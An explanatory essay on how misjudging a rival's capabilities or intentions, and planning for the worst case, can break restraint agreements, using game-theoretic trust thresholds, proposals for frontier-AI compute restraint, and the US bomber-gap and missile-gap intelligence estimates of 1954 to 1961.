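# Misperception of Rival AI Progress and Worst-Case Estimates as Causes of Defection from Restraint

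## How a mistaken estimate of a rival can end an agreement

In a restraint agreement, formal or tacit, rivals each hold back a technology on condition that the others do too. States have made such agreements about nuclear tests, missile defences and biological weapons. Some researchers now propose one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies train and run these systems on very large numbers of specialised chips, and an agreement could cap, among other things, the computing power ("compute") those chips supply.

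A party to an AI restraint agreement can't see everything its rivals do, so it has to estimate. A misperception, or false belief about a rival's capability, intention or compliance, can lead a state to defect (break or leave the agreement, openly or in secret) in response to a danger that doesn't exist. It can also lead a state to do nothing while a rival cheats. Officials make needless defection more likely when they plan around worst-case estimates, which describe the most a rival could do rather than what it will probably do.

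### What a state can get wrong

*Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy 1983) counts errors about capabilities and intentions among the misperceptions most directly relevant to war. When analyzing an agreement, it helps to divide these errors into four types.

A state can misjudge a rival's present capability. The standard examples are American fears of a bomber gap and then a missile gap in the 1950s. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) finds the same way of thinking in today's worry about an "artificial intelligence gap" with China.

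An estimate can be right about a rival's current capability and wrong about its future capability. If it overstates the future capability, waiting seems more dangerous than it is. The political scientist Robert Jervis's *War and Misperception* (1988) describes German leaders in 1914 who believed that time was against them and that a quick victory would soon be out of reach, a belief that rested partly on an exaggerated faith in the offensive.

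Intentions are harder again. Disraeli's government, on one historian's account that Jervis repeats, greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions, and even its most convinced Russophobe would have relaxed if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. (Of course, if the British could have read them, the tsar could have planted them.)

The remaining error is about whether the rival is keeping the rule right now, which is a separate question from what its leaders want. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, imagine Sparta misreading Athens because a junior Athenian commander acted more aggressively than his leaders wished. A false alarm occurs when a state concludes from the evidence that a complying rival is cheating.

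A state can also misjudge how its rival sees it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this kind of uncertainty "misunderstanding" and think students of conflict have neglected it. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives an example from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which claimed the treaty was aimed at it should recall the Biblical line about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. On this reasoning, the rival knows that the United States is no threat, so its objection proves that it means harm. When American troops moved towards the Yalu River in Korea, Acheson again saw no danger, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. China intervened. Jervis notes that American leaders then concluded that only unremitting hostility could explain the intervention, so their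 mistake about how China saw them led them to misjudge what China wanted.

### The security dilemma, and two readings of the same evidence

Acheson's mistake is easy to make because of what Jervis and others call the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and they respond. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its sea lanes open, but a navy that size also threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade, whatever the British intended. Jervis adds that statesmen who don't understand this will think that expense is the only drawback of building up arms, and that when in doubt they can play it safe by buying more.

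Jervis distinguishes two models that may explain why a rival expands a weapons programme shortly after one's own side has expanded a similar one. In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility although they could settle their differences. Each relies on threats, which confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates how far its opponents will go to stop it and takes their compromises for weakness. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout on Jervis's work, prescribes conciliation if the spiral model fits and firmness if the deterrence model does. Often one policy will work and the other will make matters worse.

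The analyst may have identical evidence in both cases. Jervis argues that the two camps therefore disagree less about theory than about the intentions of the particular state. The handout adds that some aggressors don't think of themselves as aggressors and may take firmness for an unprovoked attack, so conciliation can be safer even when the suspicion is correct.

Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threatening acts are more dramatic than cooperative ones. The Soviet withdrawal from Finland after 1945, for example, made little impression in Washington. I think his view is plausible but not established.

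He supports it with a series of cases and some psychology, and concedes that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relationships, which biases the sample. In a famous example of the opposite error, British leaders in the 1930s, mindful of how the First World War had started, treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances.

### Two games and a threshold

Game theory makes it possible to say how much trust an agreement needs. Take two states that each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain or to race. One state's payoffs, with illustrative numbers, are these:

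| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R = 10 | S = −10 |
| **State races** | T = 8 | P = 4 |

A state's payoff is R when both sides show restraint, T when it races alone, P when both race, and S when only its rival races. In both games relevant here, P is higher than S, so a state that expects its rival to race will race too. If R is higher than T, the state prefers joint restraint to every other outcome, and the game is an assurance game (also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma). If T is higher than R, and R is still higher than P, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

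Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth qR + (1−q)S on average, and racing is worth qT + (1−q)P. Restraint is at least as good when

q(R−T) ≥ (1−q)(P−S).

The left side is what restraint gains if the rival restrains, and the right side is what it loses if the rival races, each weighted by its probability. With T below R, solving for q gives

q ≥ (P−S) / ((P−S) + (R−T)).

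This is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is still the state's best choice. With the numbers in the table, it is 14/(14+2), or 0.875, which is high even though the state prefers joint restraint to any other outcome. At q = 0.9, restraint is worth 8 and racing 7.6. At q = 0.8, restraint is worth 6 and racing 7.2, so a drop of ten percentage points in one intelligence estimate is enough to end the agreement.

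Errors about a rival's intentions and compliance change q, but errors about its capability can cause defection by changing the payoffs, even if q stays the same. Suppose a state is 90% confident in its rival but overestimates how far ahead the rival could get in secret, so that S looks like −30 instead of −10. The threshold rises to 34/36, about 0.94, and the state defects even though it is still 90% confident in its rival. If the state could instead absorb a betrayal and catch up, so that S is 0, the threshold falls to two thirds. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest driver of the security dilemma, and that inspection could ease it when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to.

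Planning literally for the worst case means setting q to zero. R and T then drop out of the comparison, and the state races in both games because 4 exceeds −10. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on rival railways near the Persian–Afghan border that comes close to this reasoning. Its author recommended building after comparing the outcomes if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both built, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

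Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive the same threshold from the other end, as a ceiling on mistrust (12.5% with these numbers), and they add a condition. Both sides have to be under the ceiling. If one state trusts its rival completely but knows that the rival doesn't trust it, it expects the rival to race, and so races itself. This is where the mirror error bites, since a state that merely *thinks* its rival distrusts it can reason the same way. (Games with private information take this further.)

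If T rises to 12, racing yields 12 and restraint yields 10 when the rival restrains. When the rival races, racing yields 4 and restraint yields −10. Racing is better in both cases and therefore at every q, so no belief about the rival makes restraint the better choice in a single play. Restraint can be the better choice in repeated play, because a state may give up a gain now to keep the other's cooperation later. But this requires each side to notice when the other defects, so errors about compliance matter again.

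Whether T exceeds R for advanced AI is disputed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it does not, at least for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. If such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, the paper argues, building it invites a pre-emptive attack, and losing control of it would be ruinous for the builder too. The paper's illustrative payoffs, interpreted to fit its verbal description of the game, are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 when both race and 0 for the state left behind. These put the threshold at one ninth, or about 11%. Nobody measured these payoffs or the ones in the table above, and thresholds as far apart as 11% and 87.5% are both consistent with the label "assurance game".

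*Some Simple Economics of AGI* takes the other side.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses for safety immediately loses security by this measure, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future, so states face a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is about whether the winner of a race would be safe.

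Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the decision to build depends on the estimate of the rival. The United States puts the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10%. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers that outcome equally bad, so it builds. If it had put the chance of China building one at 5%, the same reasoning would have led it to hold off.

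### Would the truth have changed the decision?

A state that defects while holding a false belief about its rival does not necessarily defect because of that belief. Two governments might both wrongly think that a rival is probably cheating. One prefers mutual restraint to racing while the rival restrains (R > T), so it would restrain if it learned the truth. The other has the opposite preference (T > R) and would have raced anyway, though it too will cite the cheating when it leaves the agreement.

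Misperception can also be harmless. A state whose threshold is 0.875 behaves the same whether it believes q is 0.9 or 0.99. An overly trusting state may stay in an agreement that it would have left if it had accurate information. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Stein*, Arthur Stein argued in 1982 that misperception matters in a much narrower range of cases than scholars had supposed, and can produce cooperation as well as conflict.

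Some races also happen because both sides prefer to race. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player earns 2 points per round if both are reckless and 1 if both are careful. If only one is reckless, that player earns 2.4 and the careful one earns 0.6. The game becomes a dilemma because a risk of ruin builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always careful expect 59 points each, while two who are always reckless expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. The careful pair therefore does better once the risk of ruin exceeds about 13%. Players who estimate a lower risk will race even if they judge each other accurately.

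To tell the cases apart, a historian needs to know what the leaders believed, what was true, and what they would have done had they believed the truth. The last is the hardest to establish, and Jervis attempts it for the 1930s. American and Japanese leaders often misread each other, but Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred war to accepting that dominance, so the escalation revealed a conflict that already existed. Jervis is less sure about 1914. He suspects that the leaders' misjudgments of each other's intentions that July were not crucial, but thinks they would have made concessions had they known the war would last four years.

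A government's conduct alone rarely reveals whether it armed out of fear or greed, since both can produce the same arms programme. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, says that if fear was the cause, the archives should show that leaders privately saw their own conduct as defensive, regretted the rivalry, welcomed measures to stabilise it, and held back from a settlement mainly because they feared exploitation. Private papers and a government's response to an offer of mutual inspection are better evidence than speeches, although a government that wants restraint may still refuse inspectors to protect unrelated secrets.

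Surveys can measure preferences more directly. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, questioned members of the US Senate and surrogates for the Soviet elite. He found signs that each side most preferred mutual disarmament but believed the other would rather arm while its rival disarmed. He called this a perceptual dilemma, an assurance game that both players mistake for a prisoner's dilemma. The Soviet half of the evidence is weak because he couldn't survey the Politburo itself. In *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), Plous also accepted that the two sides' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma through much of the Cold War.

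Another way to test whether a mistaken estimate led a state to defect is to look at what the state does once it learns of the mistake. If it slows down, the mistake probably contributed to the defection. If it carries on, that suggests other motives, but not conclusively, because a government that has committed money and reputation to a contest finds it harder to withdraw than to have stayed out. A single wrong forecast also doesn't show that an analyst reasoned badly, since a rival correctly judged 90% likely to comply will still defect one time in ten.

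Better information cannot always make an agreement possible, even when both sides are sincere. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which each state would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, shifting power or its own idea of what safety requires makes that bargain impossible. If two states each feel secure only with the larger army, no agreement can satisfy both, even if each has full access to the other's archives.

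## The bomber gap, 1954 to 1957

In March 1956 the US intelligence agencies jointly forecast that the Soviet Union would have 700 heavy bombers, meant to reach North America, by mid-1959. It never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers. No agreement limited bombers at the time, so neither side could defect from one. But the US government has since declassified the estimates, so readers can trace the mistake from the first sightings to the forecast and then to the correction.

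### Sightings at Moscow

American analysts had little evidence to work from. In August 1953 Philip Strong of the CIA told an Air Force panel that the best intelligence on the Soviet interior was photography the Luftwaffe had taken during the Second World War, according to CIA (1992), the agency's history of its U-2 spy plane. The photographs did not reach as far east as the Urals. Analysts also had a recent reason to fear underestimating the Soviets, who had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, nearly three years before American experts expected one.

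In 1953 an American military attaché spotted a new four-engine jet bomber, which NATO later named the Bison, at an airfield south of Moscow. It looked equivalent to the American B-52, which was only then going into production, and unlike several earlier Soviet aircraft it wasn't based on a Western design. Pictures of it at the Moscow May Day show in 1954 alarmed the intelligence agencies, and that summer *US News and World Report* asked whether Russia was winning the arms race.

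The best-known episode was a 1955 air display. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history published with the declassified estimates, the same 10 Bison bombers "appear to have been" flown around the reviewing stand in different formations, so that observers thought they saw at least 20. Probably only those 10 existed, but because some of any fleet is always under repair, 20 in the air implied up to 40 in service.

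The story is probably true in outline, but accounts differ on the details. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes the same ten Bisons and Bears (the Bear was a slower turboprop bomber) flying past six times in July 1955. The military history site Weapons and Warfare puts the apparent number of Bisons at about thirty. The CIA's account places the Bisons at Aviation Day in one passage and at May Day in another, and it relies on a book by the historian Lawrence Freedman.

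In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), American intelligence agencies examined five important estimates, including heavy bomber strength, for signs of a Soviet hoax. They reasoned that Moscow could benefit from an American overestimate, because the United States would strain its economy to catch up and act too cautiously in the meantime. They added that a successful hoax usually depends on what the victim is already inclined to believe.

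A miscount at an air display accounts for only a small part of the error. In January 1956 the agencies estimated that Soviet units had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears. Even if none of those aircraft had existed, the count would have been too high by about 75, whereas the forecast turned out to be too high by more than 500. The display contributed to the error mostly by suggesting a crash programme, which led analysts to assume much higher production in the years ahead.

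### From floor space to a fleet

To forecast the size of the Soviet bomber fleet, analysts had to judge how many bombers Soviet factories could build and how many Soviet leaders would want. They based the first judgement on evidence about the factories. In 1958, for example, analysts knew that some bomber plants had gained 20 to 30 percent more floor space, much of it in high buildings suited to assembling large aircraft. They concluded that the plants could build bombers faster than they had been. But floor space sets only an upper limit on bomber output, because a plant can leave space unused or build something else in it. The same analysts believed that much of the new space was for transport aircraft.

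The second judgement had much less evidence behind it. The March 1956 forecast appeared in CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). An NIE is the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies, in which an agency may record its dissent. The analysts explained that evidence of current Soviet programmes was too fragmentary for a three-year forecast, so they also had to judge what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They reasoned that these leaders would consider it mandatory to strengthen their ability to attack American nuclear forces and, since missiles could not yet do this, would put a substantial effort into long-range bombers.

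The analysts also assumed that existing bomber units would stay at full strength as new types replaced old ones. On this basis they expected Soviet factories to produce about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears by mid-1959, with 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in operational units. At the start of the same paragraph, the analysts admitted that they lacked the intelligence data to estimate the planned size of the force with confidence.

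It was also unclear whether 700 was a worst case or a forecast. "Gross capabilities" meant the probable maximum scale of attack by forces that existed or were likely to exist. Yet the analysts also wrote that the Soviet Union was likely to acquire the forces they described, though they added that they could not say so with confidence. A general who wanted a worst-case estimate and a budget official who wanted the most likely outcome would both have used 700.

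Analysts then based further forecasts on the bomber forecast. In January 1957 they calculated that 500 Bisons would need some 350 tankers to refuel them in flight. They knew of no tankers in production or in service, but still thought the Soviets could have about 150 heavy ones by mid-1960.

Raymond Garthoff, who worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, blames the bomber error on poor information combined with mistaken assumptions about Soviet requirements. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, he also describes analysts' habit of leaning towards the most plausible worst case. They believed that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only leave the United States overprepared. Jervis criticised statesmen for holding the same belief. Garthoff adds that almost nobody considered that the American response to an estimate might change what the Soviets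 built.

Pessimism can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same agencies underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force from 1954 to 1957. They had expected the Soviets to follow the American sequence of a B-29 copy, a large intercontinental bomber, and then something like the B-52. Instead, the Soviets built large numbers of the Badger, a medium jet bomber suited to targets in Europe and Asia, and showed far less interest in heavy bombers than the agencies had assumed.

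### The forecasts and the dissents

The forecasts for heavy bombers peaked in January 1957.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Heavy bombers forecast | Number later established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | mid-1959 | about 100 (jets only) | fewer than 100 Bisons ever built |
| March 1956 | mid-1959 | 700 | never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| 1956 (annual estimate) | mid-1957 | about 220 | 65–85, as judged in May 1957 |
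| January 1957 | mid-1960 | 800 | never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| November 1957 | mid-1960 | 400–600, including tankers | as above |
| 1958 | mid-1960 | 100–200, including tankers | as above |

Garthoff puts the peak at 150. The 1954 forecast, made before the famous display, was far more accurate than the ones that followed.

All the armed services accepted the March 1956 forecast. In January 1957, the Army dissented from CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957), which predicted 500 Bisons and 300 Bears. In a long footnote, the Army's intelligence chief pointed out that the Soviets had 40 Bisons in October 1956 and would have to add more than 10 a month to reach 500 by mid-1960. The evidence showed production of two or three a month, a rate that had been roughly constant for a while. He proposed a range of 180 to 500 Bisons. Production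 of three a month would have brought the total to about 175. Even the bottom of his range was about twice what the Soviets eventually built, because he assumed that production would at least continue at the current rate, but it stopped.

By November 1957 the disagreement had spread. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, compared the annual estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, which records the competing positions in a footnote. The Air Force held that the forecast of 400 to 600 covered only bombers and that any tankers would be additional. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the figures too high, and the Navy favoured the bottom of the range.

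These positions match what each service stood to gain. A high estimate of the Soviet fleet helped the Air Force argue for more B-52s, and the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money. The Air Force was also primarily responsible for intelligence on its Soviet counterpart, and the CIA at first accepted its projections. National Security Council directives limited the CIA to economic and scientific intelligence, as Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The CIA's economic analysts could still join the debate by studying factory output.

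But self-interest doesn't explain why the Army dissented when it did. The Army and Navy were already competing with the Air Force in March 1956, when they signed the forecast of 700 bombers. The Army dissented once it had a production rate to base its argument on, and anyone with access to the evidence could check its arithmetic.

### Orders for the B-52

Early in 1956 the Air Force chief of staff told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Soviets had more Bisons than the United States had bombers of all kinds, according to Weapons and Warfare. That account is hard to believe, because the United States had well over a thousand bombers and its intelligence agencies credited the Soviets with about 40 Bisons. The chief of staff may have been comparing Bisons with B-52s only. The same article reports that the administration was forced to speed up B-52 production until it learned that the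 threat was exaggerated, but does not give the cost.

The total growth of the American bomber force is a poor measure of the estimates' effect. Strategic Air Command had about 1,000 bombers in 1954 and almost 2,000 in 1960, including 500 new B-52s, according to a Weapons and Warfare article. The B-52 was going into production before the Moscow displays, and some Americans had wanted a bigger bomber force for years. In 1948 a presidential commission called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable, as Arms Control Wonk recounts. The bomber gap probably explains the faster pace of B-52 production and the political pressure to build still more, but not the decision to build a large force.

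If the Soviets did stage the 1955 display to look stronger, they helped provoke this response from a country that could more easily afford the competition.

### What the U-2 could and could not show

The U-2 could take photographs from about 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters. It first flew over the Soviet Union in early July 1956. The Air Force was then claiming that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers, but the U-2's photographs showed none at the nine long-range bomber bases they covered. President Eisenhower's staff used this evidence to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s. The White House thus resisted further expansion once it learned the truth, which is one sign that the mistake had mattered.

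However, as the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* points out, empty bases did not by themselves mean that the Soviets weren't producing bombers. A photograph showed only what was parked at an airfield on one day, and the bombers might have been at another base or still at the factory. Photographs also could not show how many bombers Soviet planners wanted by 1960, and the forecast was weakest on this point.

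More flights might have helped, since repeated photographs of a factory give some idea of its output. But Soviet radar had tracked the U-2s, and Moscow had protested. Eisenhower, who had been told that the Soviets would detect few of the flights, halted them on 10 July. He remarked that if another country did this to the United States, the reaction would be drastic.

Secrecy made the photographs less useful within the government too. The CIA's security office allowed only people in designated posts to see the material and considered it too sensitive for the agency's publications, so many analysts who worked on Soviet forces never saw it. Six months after the flights, the official forecast still rose to 800 bombers.

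In CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), dated 16 May, the agency's Board of National Estimates judged that Soviet units probably had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. The previous year's estimate had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957. The board agreed that this cast doubt on the forecast of 800 but decided against an interim correction. It expected better evidence within months, saw inconclusive signs that Bison production was rising, and didn't want to revise the bomber figures separately from the other military forecasts. These reasons were defensible, but the forecast stayed in place until November even though the board no longer trusted it.

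The estimates came down once analysts could follow production. The CIA used U-2 photographs and other technical intelligence to study the aircraft factories in detail. By 1958 analysts had identified only one plant making Bisons. Its output had peaked at three or four a month in the summer of 1957 and then dwindled, for a total of about 85 aircraft. Analysts put total Bear production at 50 to 60. They now thought that the Bison lacked the range for flexible attacks on the United States and that the Soviets were probably counting on missiles instead.

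The 1958 analysts also distinguished what the Soviets could do from what they probably would do. They wrote that the Soviet Union could have 500 or 600 heavy bombers and tankers by mid-1963 if it wanted them, but that 200 or 300 was more likely.

The correction was much less convincing to people who didn't know about the U-2. In November 1956 the CIA began to supply lower figures for Bison production, but officials couldn't reveal where they came from. Some members of Congress suspected that the earlier estimates had been inflated to win money for the Air Force, or that the White House had ordered lower ones to hold down spending.

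The Soviet government already knew about the flights and how many bombers it had. But Eisenhower could not publish the evidence without publicly admitting that he had sent aircraft into Soviet airspace in violation of international law. He feared that he would lose public confidence at home and that the United States would look like the aggressor abroad. In January 1961, days before he left office, he finally told Congress that the bomber gap "was always a fiction" and that the missile gap showed every sign of being the same.

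## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The second gap that Eisenhower called a fiction concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. Neither country had a defence against them. In December 1957 the US intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1962. In mid-1961 it had four launchers. As with bombers, the two countries had no arms-control agreement to break.

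### Four launches and a forecast

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test. American analysts concluded that the Soviets had probably fired two ICBMs, on 21 August and 7 September, from a new range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Rockets from the same range then put the first two artificial satellites into orbit, Sputnik on 4 October and a much heavier one on 3 November.

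Analysts had seen no other flights by rockets of this size when they completed CIA's National Intelligence Estimate *The Soviet ICBM Program* in December 1957. They had good evidence of at least 300 tests of shorter-range missiles since 1953, with few failures, which gave them reason to respect Soviet engineers. But the Joint Staff's intelligence deputy thought the August and September flights were rehearsals for the satellite launches, and that flight tests of a specific ICBM hadn't yet begun.

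The agencies expected the Soviets to have up to 10 prototype missiles with trained units between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviets could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10. The analysts called 500 missiles a "substantial operational capability" and noted that they had chosen the number arbitrarily. In a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number to the bomber forecasts. By his account, American targeting studies had shown that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit their targets in the United States, and when the bombers did not appear, Air Force analysts applied the same number to missiles.

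In November 1957 a committee appointed by Eisenhower finished the Gaither Report, a secret review of early warning and civil defence. It warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground as early as 1959, and its contents soon reached the newspapers. Kaplan points out that the committee's members could not have known how little evidence supported the missile forecasts.

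The declassified estimate from late 1957 gives 100 and 500 Soviet ICBMs as successive stages of a single forecast, which the Air Force accepted along with the other agencies. The only dissent in its conclusions came from the Army and concerned the missile's range. A CIA briefing text, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, dates the 500 missiles to between mid-1960 and mid-1962. Some later accounts misdescribe this forecast. Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association, says that the CIA predicted 100 missiles by 1960 and the Air Force predicted 500. The Air Force may have had a higher figure of its own, but it did not formally split with the CIA over numbers until 1960.

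Thielmann also writes that the Soviets had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960. The CIA later counted four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. The counts may differ because one covers missiles and the other launchers. By either count, the forecasts were too high by a factor of dozens.

### The forecasts against the launchers

From February 1960 the agencies forecast launchers as well as missiles, because a missile without a launcher can't be fired in a first salvo. The table draws on a once-classified history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprint. The August 1960 figures come from the State Department Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* and from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September 1961 figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength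 and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy | Launchers later established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 missiles | same | same | 4 to 38 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low side of the range | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
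| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | low side of the range | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | same as majority | 91 |

The State Department's intelligence office often made estimates closer to the Air Force's than to the CIA's. In June 1961 it estimated that the Soviets then had 75 to 125 launchers.

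### What the Soviets could build and what they probably would build

In 1957 U.S. intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviets "could probably" produce and deploy 500 missiles on the schedule the agencies gave. They also wrote that the Soviets would seek a substantial ICBM force as rapidly as possible, and they had defined a substantial force as 500 missiles. Anyone who read the two statements together would take 500 as a prediction.

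Critics of the administration then compared this number with the American schedule, which, according to Kaplan, called for 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Comparing the most one side could build with what the other plans to build will produce a gap even if the two programmes are identical.

Analysts also calculated, in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 to have a very high assurance of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. This calculation could help in deciding how to protect a base, but it wasn't evidence that the Soviets were building the missiles. By August 1960 the agencies conceded that such results varied too much with the assumptions to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals.

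Thomas Gates, the new defence secretary, told Congress in January 1960 that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability" and that the latest ones described what the Soviets would probably do. He said the new figures showed no missile gap. A year earlier his predecessor had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator Lyndon Johnson called a hearing to find out why the administration had changed the basis of its estimates.

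Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told Johnson's hearing that the yardstick was only part of the explanation, because the agency also had new evidence. The Hyland panel, a group of outside experts, had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met that August, it counted only 15 and concluded that the Soviets were proceeding at a deliberate pace and had not launched a crash programme.

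Dulles had a good case, but the administration had changed its method and lowered its numbers at the same time, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the drop came from the new method. The administration could have avoided some of the suspicion by always reporting both the largest force the Soviets could have and the most likely one. Roger Hilsman, the head of State Department intelligence, asked for both figures in June 1961.

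Gates's method was sounder than the old one, but it didn't correct the error. The low end of the "probable" range for mid-1961 was 140 launchers, 35 times the true number.

### Ignorance, interest, elections and bluff

Honest uncertainty explains much of the error, because agencies with opposing interests all overestimated. In August 1960, the Air Force's forecast for mid-1963 was too high by 609 Soviet launchers. The CIA, which did not buy missiles, forecast 309 too many. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, still forecast 109 too many.

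All of them had missed the Soviets' decision, probably made in about 1958, to deploy very few of their first ICBM, which American analysts called the SS-6. It worked well as a rocket but was impractical as a weapon, because crews couldn't keep it fuelled for long and each site needed an enormous amount of support equipment. The Soviets put their effort into a smaller successor, but went on testing the SS-6, which was also their main space booster. Parkinson and Potter note that these tests were the strongest evidence available to the analysts, who naturally expected the Soviets to deploy the missile they were testing.

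The evidence against a large Soviet missile force was mostly that analysts couldn't find signs of one. Roland Inlow of the CIA estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need numerous factories and perhaps 500,000 construction workers, but analysts saw no sign of such an effort. In 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. Most agencies attributed the lack of confirmed sites to the large areas that American aircraft hadn't photographed. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

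As with bombers, the Air Force gained from a high estimate, and this shows in how much higher its numbers were and how long it defended them. Early in 1960 it briefed the other agencies on an extensive list of suspected Soviet launch sites, but at first did not share the supporting data with the committee responsible for checking them. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to make a formal request to his own service. Intelligence officers in Strategic Air Command argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, which meant that photographs showing only such buildings could not count as evidence against the forecast.

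U.S. intelligence officials also genuinely disagreed about what the Soviets wanted. The Air Force's intelligence chief believed they sought decisive military superiority and would not settle for deterrence, so he expected a larger missile force than others did from the same evidence.

The Army and Navy's low figures were the closest to the truth. According to Kaplan, few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because both services obviously stood to gain from them.

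People outside the government often saw only one agency's estimates. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. RAND's strategists then relied on Air Force figures without knowing that other agencies had lower ones. They checked whether their conclusions held for attacks by as few as 150 missiles and thought this left a generous margin for error, while the Army and Navy were predicting 50.

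RAND's Albert Wohlstetter made the most influential argument of this period in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", published in January 1959. He wrote that the important question was how much of the American force would survive a surprise attack, not how many missiles each side had, and he thought the bombers were dangerously exposed. His concern did not depend on the Soviets having more missiles, but its urgency depended on the inflated forecasts, because a handful of missiles could not have destroyed the bomber bases.

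In 1958 Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Air Force secretary who hoped to run for president in 1960, heard that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. His informant, Thomas Lanphier, worked for the company that made the Atlas missile. At meetings that August with Allen Dulles, the CIA director, the CIA said it had counted six Soviet ICBM tests. Lanphier replied that this couldn't be right, because the official forecast had the Soviets deploying 100 ICBMs within a year or two, and in his company's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready. He was right that the test count and the forecast couldn't both be correct. He thought the error was in the count, but over the following months Dulles and his staff concluded that the forecast was wrong.

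John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap, telling a television audience in October 1960 that the Soviets were going to be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Thielmann thinks Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend, but concedes that the intelligence agencies had given him estimates that they later lowered. It is hard to establish whether Kennedy believed the Air Force's figures or merely found them useful. Politicians made the gap famous, but they took up the issue after the agencies had produced their forecast of 500.

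Khrushchev worked to make the Americans believe in the missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and he boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he said that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

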